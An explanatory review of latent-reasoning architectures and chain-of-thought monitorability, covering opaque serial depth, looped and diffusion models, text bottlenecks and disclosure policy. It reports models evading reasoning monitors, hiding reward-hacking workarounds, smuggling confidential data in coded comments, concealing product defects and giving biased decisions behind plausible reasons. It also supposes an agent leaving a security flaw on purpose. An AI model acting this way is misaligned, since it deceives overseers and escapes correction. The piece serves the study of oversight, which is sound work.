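A model with 10 layers that run once and 50 that repeat has a depth of 9,460 with two rounds and 276,060 with 64. After the last round, the model writes a token and starts again at the first layer, so in the basic design a longer output doesn't add depth.

There is no obvious reason to worry more about a looped model than about an ordinary model of the same depth. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a developer could replace a 120-layer model with 60 layers run twice, for about the same depth. But they estimate that ordinary scaling would take three or four years to double the depth of leading models, while running the layers a second time can double it immediately.

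The number of rounds is also much easier to change than the number of layers. Geiping and colleagues trained their 3.5-billion-parameter model with an average of 32 rounds and could then run it with 64. A developer who releases a looped model that runs few rounds may therefore be able to increase the number later with little or no further training, if more rounds still improve the answers.

### Caches that let early rounds read late results

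Some looped models do gain depth as they generate text, because of a memory-saving method that Geiping and colleagues also proposed. Normally every round would store its own keys and values at every position, so ten rounds would need ten times the memory of one. With this method, the rounds can share a smaller number of slots.

Suppose a model runs ten rounds per token and has five slots. Round 6 overwrites what round 1 stored, round 7 overwrites what round 2 stored, and so on. When the model begins its next token, round 1 reads the first slot, which holds the result of round 6 from the previous token. By its own round 6, the new token has added five more rounds of work to that result, and it stores the outcome in the first slot for the following token's round 1 to read. After 1,000 tokens the chain is about 5,000 rounds long, although each token goes through only ten.

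The bounded-depth argument fails for such a model, because late results reach early computation without appearing in the text. The model still has to produce tokens to keep the chain going, but they could be filler or about something else. Sheffield and colleagues agree that the depth of this variant grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A safety argument that counts only the rounds per token would not account for this growth. However, training may not teach a model to do long reasoning along this path.

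### Vectors and invented tokens in place of words

Coconut, which Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to replace written steps altogether. It feeds the network's final vector back into the first layer without choosing a token. After some number of these latent steps, the model returns to writing.

Suppose the example model takes 100 latent steps. Each step depends on the one before, and nobody can read anything in between, so the depth is 100 × 5,160 = 516,000. If the same model writes 100 tokens instead, it does about the same amount of computation, but the depth stays at 5,160 because there is a readable token after every pass.

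Gradients can also pass through a vector during training, but not through a sampled token. When latent steps are trained this way, nothing favours steps with a meaning people would recognise.

Ramji and colleagues (2026) still have the model reason in tokens, but they add tokens with no human meaning to the vocabulary and train the model to reason with them. Sheffield and colleagues assign this design the same depth as Coconut for the same number of steps, because a reader can see the tokens but has no reason to expect them to be understandable.

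A vector can hold thousands of times as many bits as a token, so the two designs differ greatly in how much each step can carry. Sheffield and colleagues considered a simpler definition under which any narrow enough channel would count as readable. This definition would be easier to apply, but under it invented tokens would count as no more opaque than English. The researchers suspect that vectors would start to outperform written reasoning at a smaller scale of training than invented tokens would, so the simpler definition might still identify the opaque design that developers are more likely to use.

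"Soft thinking" lies between words and free vectors. Instead of drawing one token, the software feeds in a blend of all the candidates:

input = Σ p(v) · e(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Here p(v) is the token's probability and e(v) is its usual input vector. If a model gives "left" a probability of 60% and "right" 40%, the next pass receives 0.6 e(left) + 0.4 e(right). In principle the model could then explore both options at once, but Wu and colleagues (2025) studied the method and concluded that language models are "single-threaded reasoners". Sheffield and colleagues still count every blended step towards depth, because such blends never occur in pretraining and have no clear equivalent in language.

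The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang, Cai and colleagues introduced in August 2026, is harder to recognise from outside because it still writes ordinary tokens. A second channel carries activations from each position to the next. The tokens may remain good English, because the model learned to predict human text while it learned to use this channel. But the model can reason through the activations for the whole length of its context, and a legibility test on the text would not detect this. If each of 131,072 positions added a full pass to the chain of computation, its depth would be about 676 million.

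### Recurrent layers

Older language models used recurrent layers, which keep a summary of the text and update it at every token. A chain of computation in such a network can move up one layer or along to the next token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore find that depth grows with L + T, the number of layers plus the number of tokens, whereas in a transformer it grows only with the logarithm of T. For a text of 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithm of T is 17.

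Modern recurrent layers mostly avoid this because their updates are simpler. In Mamba, a well-known design, each number in the summary changes roughly like this:

s(t) = a(t) · s(t−1) + b(t)

The values a(t) and b(t) depend on the layer's input at token t but not on the previous summary. Two updates in a row therefore combine into a single update of the same kind:

s(t+1) = [a(t+1) · a(t)] · s(t−1) + [a(t+1) · b(t) + b(t+1)]

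As with the list of shuffles, a computer can combine the updates in pairs, so it needs only 17 rounds for 131,072 tokens. Depth depends on the shallowest circuit that gives the same result, even though software usually runs these layers one token at a time. Sheffield and colleagues therefore rate Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

DeltaNets, a related design, update a table of numbers, so combining two updates requires multiplying tables. With tables of 128 rows and columns, each combination takes about 8 operations in sequence, so 17 rounds of combining take about 136, already more than the 86 in a full layer of the example model.

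This explains the unusually high depth per layer of Kimi-K3, an open model whose layers of this type are called Kimi Delta Attention. Sheffield and colleagues describe the model as the one recent exception to the lack of depth growth in open models since GPT-4, and consider it somewhat concerning for monitoring. They think it is probably less concerning than a model that reached the same depth by adding ordinary layers. That seems right, because a long series of simple updates can do less than the same number of flexible ones. The increase in depth is also small compared with Coconut's, where every step adds a complete forward pass.

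### Memories stored as activations

Some agents keep notes between sessions. If the notes are text, they add no opaque depth, because each session starts from something a person can read. An agent could instead store activations and load them later. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a stored item could contain the result of any amount of earlier computation that was never written as text, so the model's size and context length would not limit its opaque depth.

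Suppose the example model saves activations at the end of each session and builds on them in the next. After 50 sessions, the chain could have a depth of 50 × 5,160 = 258,000, even if the model wrote out its reasoning normally in every session. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat less worrying than Coconut because the loop is slower, and they suggest a variant of their definition that ignores loops taking a day or a week per step.

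A model can also store information in its weights. Test-time training updates the weights repeatedly while the model works on a task, so later tokens pass through the changed network. An update could in principle carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Sheffield and colleagues are most concerned about versions where earlier training teaches the model to make useful updates, since that rewards it for storing information it can use later but nobody can read. They exclude ordinary retraining between tasks.

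Groups of agents could also exchange activations. The longest chain through the group then sets the depth of the unreadable computation, and the total amount grows with the number of agents. Sheffield and colleagues warn that developing a deeply recurrent model may take a lot of research, but connecting many copies of it this way could then be very easy.

The table compares how depth grows, ignoring constant factors. L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the width, and n the number of rounds or steps. Most rows come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The row for looped models comes from Sheffield and colleagues, and the row for unreadable drafts comes from Engels and colleagues.

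| Design | What it carries forward outside the text | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Nothing that can return to a lower layer | L · (log T + log D) |
| Looped transformer, separate cache for each round | The result of each round | n · L · (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers, general case | A running summary in each layer | (L + T) · log D |
| Continuous latent thoughts | The final vector, as the next input | n · L · (log T + log D) |
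| Text diffusion with readable drafts | Nothing unreadable | L · (log T + log D) |
| Text diffusion with unreadable drafts | Drafts of the whole passage | n · L · (log T + log D) |
| Memory stored as activations | Activations from earlier sessions | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

### DiffusionGemma and the readability of drafts

The two rows for text diffusion differ only in whether people can read the drafts. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma is the best-studied example. It starts with 256 random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 steps. Each step passes the next one a draft and, for every position, a blend of candidate tokens, as in soft thinking. The model then adds the finished passage to the text and starts on the next 256 tokens.

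Engels and colleagues calculated that DiffusionGemma has 28.6 times the depth of the comparable Gemma 4 model if the drafts are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable. The higher figure assumes that the model runs all 48 steps, but it usually stops after 12 to 16. This reduces the depth to about a third, which is still nearly ten times that of Gemma 4.

The draft tokens are ordinary words, but the blends are vectors. To find out whether these vectors carried anything that words could not, the researchers kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position in one version, and only tokens with a probability above 3% in another. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so it apparently didn't need the rest of the vector.

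The researchers also checked whether the remaining candidate tokens were meaningful. They ran the model on 800 real user prompts and compared the candidates at every step with the finished text. A candidate counted as explained if it was the final token at that position, appeared within ten positions of it, or was similar in meaning to one of these tokens. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the candidates were explained even at the first steps. With the top eight, many candidates remained unexplained late in the process. By then the model was usually confident in one token and the other seven were probably noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they carried information.

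These results make the 1.1 figure reasonable for this model, but reading the drafts would be a lot of work. For a 256-token passage with eight candidates at each position, a monitor would have to read 2,048 tokens per step, or about 33,000 over 16 steps. The tests also measured whether the model could do without the rest of the vector on standard benchmarks, which gave it no incentive to conceal its reasoning.

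Knowing what each draft contains doesn't necessarily explain how the model reached its answer. Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer first. An early draft said 9. The model then filled in its reasoning later in the passage and went back to change the answer to 8. Someone reading only the final text would see the answer before the reasoning, and might think the model had written the reasoning afterward to justify the answer.

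In another case, the final text lacked a step that the model had used. The model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes succeeded by writing the 3 in its drafts, using it to work out the later numbers, and replacing it with "Gold" at the end.

DiffusionGemma scored about the same as Gemma 4 on the monitorability tests from Guan and colleagues. The comparison excluded several tests, including the only one available for misbehaviour, which was dropped because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it. The answers also ran over many passages, and the model passes only text from one passage to the next. Engels and colleagues caution that future models may be less readable. DiffusionGemma's design pulls its vectors towards those of real words, and a different design or a lot of reinforcement learning for correct answers could weaken that pull.

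Other diffusion models, such as LLaDA and Dream, pass only tokens from one step to the next. Sheffield and colleagues don't count these as deeper than ordinary models, but they expect the reasoning to be harder to follow because so many tokens change at once.

### Decoding latent steps

The loss of text would matter less if researchers could reliably translate latent steps into words. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work on CODI, a model trained to compress its written reasoning into vectors. The researchers converted the vectors into likely tokens and found recognisable intermediate results. When they changed the vectors, the model's behaviour changed as expected, which is better evidence than readable tokens alone.

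Looped models may be easier to decode if they were trained to work with varying numbers of rounds, because the final layers must then be able to turn the activations from each round into a token. In an informal test of Ouro, a small looped model, more than 95% of tokens were the same after every round. A monitor could focus on the few that changed, but it couldn't tell from the tokens alone why they changed.

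*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) reports that monitorability depends more on the structure of the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is written or latent. This is encouraging for developers, who have that access, but less helpful to outside auditors who see only the output, because they cannot read latent reasoning.

Probes can also decode a model's activations accurately without showing what the model computes. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a looped model with only 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input leaked information about the reward. Linear probes then classified its activations perfectly at every round. But probes did just as well on the model before this training and on the input vectors alone, and a single bit recording whether the leak was present did almost as well. The probes could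 therefore have got all their information from the input rather than from anything the loop computed.

Sheffield and colleagues doubt that tools for reading activations can replace the chain of thought soon. They expect deeply recurrent models to be harder to interpret than today's, because such models may follow several lines of thought at once or use concepts that people don't have. They also warn against training a model to convert its activations into long passages of English and back between steps, which would only appear to solve the problem. If the passages preserved the activations almost perfectly, the system would still be a latent reasoner, using text that looks like English as a code.

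### Why developers want these designs

Written reasoning is slow. Engels and colleagues also see the information lost each time a model picks a token as a real incentive to switch to vectors. A few latent steps can replace many more written ones, so answers take less compute. Looping saves memory by reusing one set of weights. Recurrent layers keep a fixed-size summary, while attention needs a cache that grows with the text. Diffusion produces many tokens in parallel.

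There is also reason to expect developers to stay with text. Engels and colleagues describe natural-language reasoning as a strong local optimum, meaning that small changes to a model trained on human text tend to make it worse, even if a very different way of reasoning would eventually be better. Moving to pure latent reasoning would therefore probably take a lot of training.

A design that feeds each position's final vector into the next also has to process a training text in order, so it loses parallel training. Looping within a token doesn't have this problem, which may be why it looks more practical. Even so, recent looped models in the open literature use few rounds. Ouro uses four, and the 20-billion-parameter Loopie uses two.

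### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The most prominent argument about these designs concerns a model whose architecture is not public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more reasoning, and most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and more often wrote almost none.

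On two tests, Astra was harder to monitor even when it wrote as much as Sol. In one, a patient's opinion swayed the answer, but the reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent. Astra also chose milder words on coding tasks that couldn't be solved honestly, and often presented a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra usually smuggled out confidential figures in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

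The differences were larger in tests of what Astra could do when told to hide or change its reasoning:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, for texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability in the AI Security Institute's test | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a CoT monitor caught when the model tried to evade it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

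In another experiment, the researchers told Astra to attack a decoy server. The CoT monitor caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. When the prompt added only that a monitor was reading the reasoning, the monitor caught substantially fewer, and some successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every successful attack.

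The explanation for these results is disputed. Around the time of Astra's release, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, and that the technique would make less of the model's thinking visible. Its source was a person with knowledge of Astra's development. The site also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought readable.

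OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's and that monitorability was declining for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the rise in CoT controllability, and fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the reasoning was involved. It found that controllability had risen together with the ability to work without a chain of thought, and it was still investigating the cause.

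These statements are compatible with a looped design that uses few rounds but don't confirm one, and the system card's statement about architecture covers only controllability. Extra depth would most directly affect what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The AI Security Institute estimated at the time that Astra's no-CoT horizon in mathematics was more than eight times Sol's. Sheffield and colleagues infer that Astra could be deeper than its immediate predecessors. They think greater depth may have contributed significantly to the loss of monitorability, but they say the cause is unclear.

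Other outsiders have asked what Pachocki's figure measures. If it refers to a single token, it wouldn't rule out a shared cache that lets the chain grow over a whole answer. An independent tester gave OpenAI's models long lists of simple calculations, each depending on earlier results, and didn't let them write out any working. Astra managed lists about four times as long as the next-best model could. The tester then found that Astra was probably using statistical shortcuts on some lists. With the most obvious shortcuts removed, it still managed lists about three times as long. That is a striking lead for a model about as deep as GPT-4, but better training could also produce it.

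The system card contains some evidence against very long hidden chains. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that normally take it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to work on them secretly during a programming job. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions detected the mathematics every time. A model that could reason through its cache for thousands of tokens should have been able to leave at least some of that work out of the text. So Astra probably still needs to write out its reasoning to solve long problems, whatever its architecture.

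Critics of the reported design often worry more about later models than about Astra. If OpenAI does use a loop, its depth may be adjustable, and competition could lead OpenAI to increase it. Other developers might also adopt deeper loops because they believe OpenAI already has. Pachocki gave the same fear as a reason for speaking out, saying that confused reporting could start a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

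## Designs that force decisions through the text

The dispute over Astra is about designs that may add routes around the text. Other researchers have tried to close the routes that an ordinary transformer already has, so that a model's answer can depend only on what it has written. They use a text bottleneck, in which a later computation receives only the text produced by an earlier one.

### What a bottleneck has to achieve

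Let Q be the question, T the written reasoning and A the answer. The goal is

I(A;Q|T) = 0

The left-hand side is a conditional mutual information. It measures how many bits Q reveals about A to someone who has already read T:

I(A;Q|T) = H(A|T) − H(A|T,Q)

H stands for entropy, the average number of bits of uncertainty that remain. Suppose the reasoning on a multiple-choice question rules out two of the four options and then stops. Someone who reads only T thinks B and C are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. If someone who also sees the question can be sure that the model will answer C, no uncertainty remains, and I(A;Q|T) is 1, meaning that one bit has reached the answer without appearing in the text.

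The condition is equivalent to p(A|Q,T) = p(A|T), which makes Q → T → A a Markov chain. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful chain of thought by this condition.

An ordinary transformer breaks the condition because its answer tokens can attend to the question as well as to the reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that, on average, 71% of the final answer token's attention went to the question and 29% to the reasoning. The direct route from question to answer is clearly in use, although these percentages don't measure influence, since one decisive word can matter more than a hundred others.

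An ordinary model can also appear to meet the condition without relying on its reasoning. If every chain of thought ends by stating an answer, such as "so the answer is C", and the model always repeats that letter, then T predicts A perfectly and I(A;Q|T) is zero, even if the model chose C before it wrote anything. Researchers therefore have to edit the text or the question and see whether the answer changes. With a true bottleneck, the condition holds for edited texts too, because the step that produces the answer never receives the question.

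### Taking the question away

Lyu and colleagues built an early bottleneck in 2023. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that rewrites the question in code or another formal language, which a computer then executes. The computer receives only the program, so the answer depends entirely on text that a reader can check line by line. But this works only for problems that the model can state formally, and the model can still choose an answer first and write a program that just prints it.

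Also in 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a model split a question into sub-questions and answer each one in a separate context. A context that contains only "What year did this company go bankrupt?" can't be swayed by a hint elsewhere in the original question. The model then combines the answers in a final context. If that context also contains the original question, the hint can still sway the final answer directly.

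In a design by Viteri and colleagues that keeps natural language, a transformer reads the question and writes up to 150 tokens of reasoning. The software then deletes the question, and the same transformer has to predict the answer from the reasoning alone. Training rewards reasoning that makes the correct answer more likely than an untrained copy's reasoning does, and penalises text to which the original model assigns low probability.

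The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 in this way and compared it with a version that could still see the question when it answered:

| Task | Accuracy before training (%) | Question visible (%) | Question removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| Simpler word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
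| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 |
| Average | 19.2 | 70.2 | 66.6 |

The bottleneck lowered scores by 3.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.2 on MMLU and only about 1.2 on the other four tasks. MMLU questions mostly test recall, so the model may have had less to work out in the text and more to copy into it. If the short text leaves out one of the answer options, for instance, the answering step can't consider it. The gains over the untrained model look larger than they are, because guessing on MMLU would score 25%. Some of the training must have gone into learning the format.

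When the researchers damaged the reasoning, for example by deleting some of its tokens, the bottleneck model lost 25 percentage points more accuracy than the other version on ARC-Challenge and 4 more on MMLU. On addition, it lost slightly less than the other version. Before training, the model did addition by listing the numbers and guessing a total. Afterwards, it wrote out running totals, which a reader can check.

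Other models could also use the reasoning, including GPT-2, a small, old model. Viteri and colleagues take this as evidence that the text doesn't contain a private code. It is good evidence against an elaborate code, but GPT-2 would also benefit from a text that states the answer. The researchers claim only that the text is sufficient to produce the answer, not that it mirrors the computation that produced the text.

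### Hiding the question from the answer

Deleting the question is impractical when an answer depends on a long document, because the reasoning would have to repeat every relevant detail. CASE keeps the question in place but prevents answer tokens from attending to the masked question tokens by setting those attention weights to zero in every layer.

The model first learns to work under this restriction. Besides normal examples, Wang and colleagues trained it on three altered kinds:

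- The question stays the same, but the reasoning argues for a different answer, which the model has to give.
- The question contains a misleading hint, but the reasoning and the correct answer don't change.
- The question is empty, and the model has to answer from the reasoning.

The method was tested on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. On easy science questions, replacing the reasoning with dots changed Llama's answer 4% of the time before training with the mask and 64% of the time after it. Replacing the question while keeping the reasoning changed the answer 36% of the time before training and 0.2% after. Most of the improvement came from the mask, since training without it barely raised the overall faithfulness score.

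Average accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 70.3% for the same models without fine-tuning, but at least some of this gain came from the fine-tuning. On the harder science questions, adding the mask lowered Llama's accuracy by about 2 points, with or without the special training.

The mask leaves the answer options visible in multiple-choice tasks and the statement to be judged visible in yes-or-no tasks, which weakens it. On the yes-or-no questions, the sensitivity of Llama's answers to a change of question rose from 38% to 48%, and the visible statement is a likely reason.

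A larger gap remains even when the mask covers everything. The model could see the question while it wrote its reasoning, so the stored keys and values at the reasoning tokens can contain information about the question that isn't in the text, and the answer tokens still read them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and their proof covers only the direct route from question to answer. CASE guarantees that the answer depends on the question only through the activations at the text's positions, which can hold far more than the text does.

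A developer could close this gap by deleting the question and recomputing the activations from the text alone, as Viteri and colleagues do. Wang and colleagues tried this and got lower accuracy and lower faithfulness scores. Their models may have needed some of the information that leaked through, which makes the stricter version more valuable for monitoring.

Another proposal keeps the routes but limits how much the model can compute along them. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* suggests training a model to end its forward passes early on tokens that are easy to predict. The model would then have fewer layers for unwritten computation at those tokens, and would presumably write more. It could still make an unwritten decision during a full-length pass.

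### Rewarding text that predicts the output

A developer can also train the model to write more informative text without changing its architecture. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) proved that monitoring can work only if the reasoning carries some information about the output. They also showed that this isn't enough, because a monitor may fail to extract the information.

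*Monitorability Is Trainable*, which several of the same researchers published in October 2026, turns this into a training method. The method raises I(A;T|Q), the information the text gives about the answer to someone who already knows the prompt. A bottleneck instead sets I(A;Q|T) to zero. A model could therefore score well on I(A;T|Q) even though its answer can still draw on the prompt directly.

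For each prompt q, the model writes n pairs of a text t and an output a. The reward for pair i is

r(i) = (1/|a(i)|) · [ log p(a(i)|q,t(i)) − log( (1/n) · Σ p(a(i)|q,t(k)) ) ], summed over all n texts t(k)

Here |a(i)| is the length of the output in tokens. The formula compares the output's probability after its own text with its average probability across all the texts for that prompt. Suppose there are four texts, and a one-token answer has a probability of 80% after its own text and 10% after each of the others. The average is 27.5%, so the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the answer had a probability of 80% after each of the four texts, the reward would be 0, because it wouldn't matter which one the model had written.

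The researchers capped the highest rewards in each group so that training would concentrate on the least informative texts. They also penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given text, which discourages it from giving familiar words a private meaning. They used no monitor in training, so the model doesn't learn to evade a particular one.

They tried the method on three models that had lost monitorability in different ways:

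| Model | How it lost monitorability | Before the new training | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Rewards for short reasoning | Score of 3.48 out of 4 for coverage and legibility, down from 3.79 | 56% of the loss recovered |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rewards for passing coding tests while evading a monitor | Monitor caught 1.4% of hacks | Monitor caught 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Documents that taught it to hide product defects and described a monitor | Monitor caught 39.5% of false denials | Monitor caught 93.1% |

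The coding model improved mainly because it cheated less. Its hacking rate fell from 86% to 27%, and its rate of correct solutions rose from 11% to 49%. Undetected hacks therefore fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, although the monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks. The researchers call this replacement, because the model changes its behaviour along with its text. They call it revelation when the behaviour stays the same but the text discloses more of it. Both are progress, but a developer who wants to know what a model is inclined to do would learn more from revelation.

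Longer text doesn't explain the gain in coding, since the monitor caught only 3.9% of hacks by a version trained to write equally long reasoning. The penalty on private meanings also helped. Without it, the monitor caught 54.5% of hacks but wrongly flagged 20% of the other solutions, rather than 4%.

The paper's summary says that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability, which overstates the result for the model that had learned to write briefly. The 56% recovery was on the kind of science questions used in its training. The model recovered 42% of the loss on other exam questions and 24% on competition mathematics. It kept 73% to 82% of its token savings, so the developer would keep most of the benefit of short reasoning.

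Nobody has yet shown that the improvement lasts through further training or holds for a model that is trying to evade a monitor. The method may also be hard to extend to agents, because scoring many alternative continuations of a long task takes a lot of computation. On tests with harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting the response even though the reasoning didn't influence it any more than before. Part of that gain came because the model less often wrote a plan to comply and then didn't carry it out.

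### A long plan under a bottleneck

Suppose a 60-layer model is used to plan a break-in to a server, and the plan takes 500 steps that each depend on the one before. At one step per layer, the model needs at least nine forward passes, so it has to write down an intermediate result at least eight times. This follows from the depth limit that Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised, even without a bottleneck.

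In the last stage of a bottleneck design, the model chooses an action without access to the original instructions or files, so the text has to contain every fact about them that the action depends on. For example, if the plan requires the address of a particular machine, the text has to include that address in some form. A monitor that reads the text therefore has the same information the model had when it acted.

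Encoded text can pass through a bottleneck as easily as plain text, so a bottleneck doesn't guarantee that the text is readable. It also gives the model more reason to pack information tightly, since anything left out of the text is lost. Viteri and colleagues' training discourages this by penalizing improbable text, but the penalties could fail while the Markov condition still held.

### A quick hiring decision under a bottleneck

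Choosing which applicants to interview is a much shorter computation. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested commercial and open models with realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These details produced racial and gender differences of up to 12% in interview rates. Models could also infer an applicant's background from a college affiliation, and the resulting bias didn't show in their chains of thought.

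Suppose such a model works under a perfect bottleneck. It reads the application, and the applicant's name tips a close decision before the model writes anything. The model then writes that the applicant has limited leadership experience. The software deletes the application, and the answering step reads this sentence and rejects the applicant.

Now give the model two groups of 100 equally qualified applicants. It writes the sentence about leadership for 40 people in one group and 52 in the other, and the answering step rejects exactly those people. Interview rates are 60% and 48%. Yet I(A;Q|T) is zero, because anyone who has read the text can predict the decision, and learning the name adds nothing. The name has affected the answer only through the text, as the condition requires:

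p(A|name) = Σ p(A|T) · p(T|name), summed over all possible texts T

The bottleneck ensures that the text determines the answer, p(A|T), but the bias is in how the model chooses what to write given the name, p(T|name). The text therefore need not state what determined its content.

This model would look faithful in editing tests, because its answer would change if a researcher replaced the sentence with praise for the applicant's leadership. A monitor would see a relevant reason followed by a decision consistent with it.

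Rewarding mutual information wouldn't necessarily help either. The sentence about leadership predicts the rejection very well, so it gets a high reward. If the model rejects one applicant regardless of what it writes, every text for that applicant gets a reward of about zero, so training has no signal for correcting a completely consistent bias.

A developer can find the bias by giving the model the same application under different names and comparing the results over many applicants. To fix it, the developer has to stop the name from influencing the text. Telling the model to ignore the name isn't enough. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested this on five models with Japanese résumés, and they still favoured women. Removing the name before the model reads the application is more promising, although a college or a hobby may still reveal the same information. *Robustly Improving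 LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* found directions in the model's activations that correspond to race and gender and neutralised them, which reduced the bias in every scenario tested.

Hiring is only one example of a decision that needs few steps. In the study by Bürger and colleagues, a patient's sex influenced a diagnosis through necessary reasoning that did not mention this influence. A coding agent could similarly leave a security flaw on purpose and write that it is choosing the simpler method for readability.

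### Reporting depth before training

Bottlenecks remain research designs, and the experiments above used models well below the frontier. The policy debate is mostly about keeping the limits that ordinary transformers already have. Redwood Research has made the most detailed suggestion, in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). It asks AI companies to do three things:

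- Report the opaque serial depth of their models, or give equivalent information about the architecture, with outside verification.
- Publish evidence about how monitorable the models are, and let independent experts see the full results and run their own tests.
- Publish a policy on architectures that allow more unwritten reasoning, including how the company would trade performance against monitorability.

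The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Redwood includes prototypes because it is easier for a company to stop developing a design at an early stage. Interviews with employees, and a way for them to report false statements to the verifier, could be enough to verify the reports without showing outsiders the architecture.

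The proposal calls for disclosure and does not cap depth. It would let outsiders see a jump in depth, which they now have to infer from leaks and remarks by company scientists. Companies would have to reveal some trade secrets, which Redwood argues is justified by the public interest. Disclosing a deep loop could also set off the race that Pachocki feared confused reporting would start.

A cap on serial depth would go further. One participant in the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues that banning neuralese, an informal name for long chains of reasoning in activations, is feasible because unbounded serial depth has a precise mathematical definition. A ban on unbounded depth would be fairly easy to write, but a numerical limit would be harder because a model's measured depth depends on the counting method. Existing counts conflict on whether mixture-of-experts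 models are deeper than ordinary ones.

Measuring depth also doesn't address everything that worries Redwood. Agents could share parts of their key-value caches and communicate in ways nobody can read, while barely increasing the depth of the whole system. So Redwood also wants companies to describe how their agents communicate.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, questions whether recurrence deserves special treatment, since a larger model may also need to write less. This is a fair objection to a rule against shallow loops. It is a weaker objection to a rule against designs whose chain of unwritten computation grows with every token, because no realistic increase in model size would produce a chain as long.

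### Publishing what models can do without writing

Measuring what a model can do without its chain of thought would cover ordinary scaling as well as new architectures. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* uses such measurements for the first half of its safety argument. A developer would first show that the model lacks dangerous abilities without its chain of thought, and then show that monitoring can detect any dangerous ability the chain of thought adds.

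Redwood suggests comparing a model's score for overall ability with its score for ability without a chain of thought. In the past, both have risen together. If a new training method raised the score without a chain of thought much more than expected from that trend, the method would probably be moving reasoning out of the text. This avoids penalising a company just for building a better model.

These tests need a trained model, however. Redwood wants testers to fine-tune the model extensively on similar tasks first, so that they don't underestimate it. Ideally, the tests would also focus on abilities that matter for sabotage.

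### Committing to results or to an architecture

The discussion of a ban on neuralese starts from a proposal that companies agree to use a model internally only if it fails to complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even after testers have done their best to bring out its abilities. The monitor could use any interpretability tool the company uses in practice. The proposal doesn't mention architecture, and a company whose model completed the tasks undetected could improve its monitoring or undo the change that had made the model harder to monitor.

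The proposal is attractive because people who disagree about latent reasoning could all accept it. It would require those who expect interpretability tools to make up for lost text to show that they can, which would also give doubters a test that could prove them right.

Critics in the same discussion reply that the test comes too late. By the time a company has finished a model, the many people who worked hard on it want to release it. Repeating the training run would be extremely expensive, so they would argue about whether the testers had tried hard enough, or do a little fine-tuning to "fix" monitorability. The tests would also cover only kinds of misbehaviour someone had thought of, while an ordinary chain of thought sometimes reveals things nobody was looking for. These critics prefer a commitment not to train models with latent reasoning, possibly alongside the test.

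Evidence against a recurrent design might arrive slowly, which weakens the argument by the proposal's defender that a design is easier to stop once there is evidence against it. A recurrent design might at first do no better without a chain of thought than an ordinary one, and then improve faster with each generation. Suppose two companies start with no-CoT horizons of 3 minutes, and one company's horizon doubles every year while the other's doubles every six months. After a year the horizons are 6 and 12 minutes, a difference that current methods couldn't reliably detect. By the time the difference was large enough to detect, the second company might have built its products around the design.

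Another participant sees the proposal as an indirect limit on capabilities, since ordinary scaling also increases unwritten reasoning. Its supporters may consider this an advantage, but it would make companies less willing to sign.

### The price of avoiding recurrence

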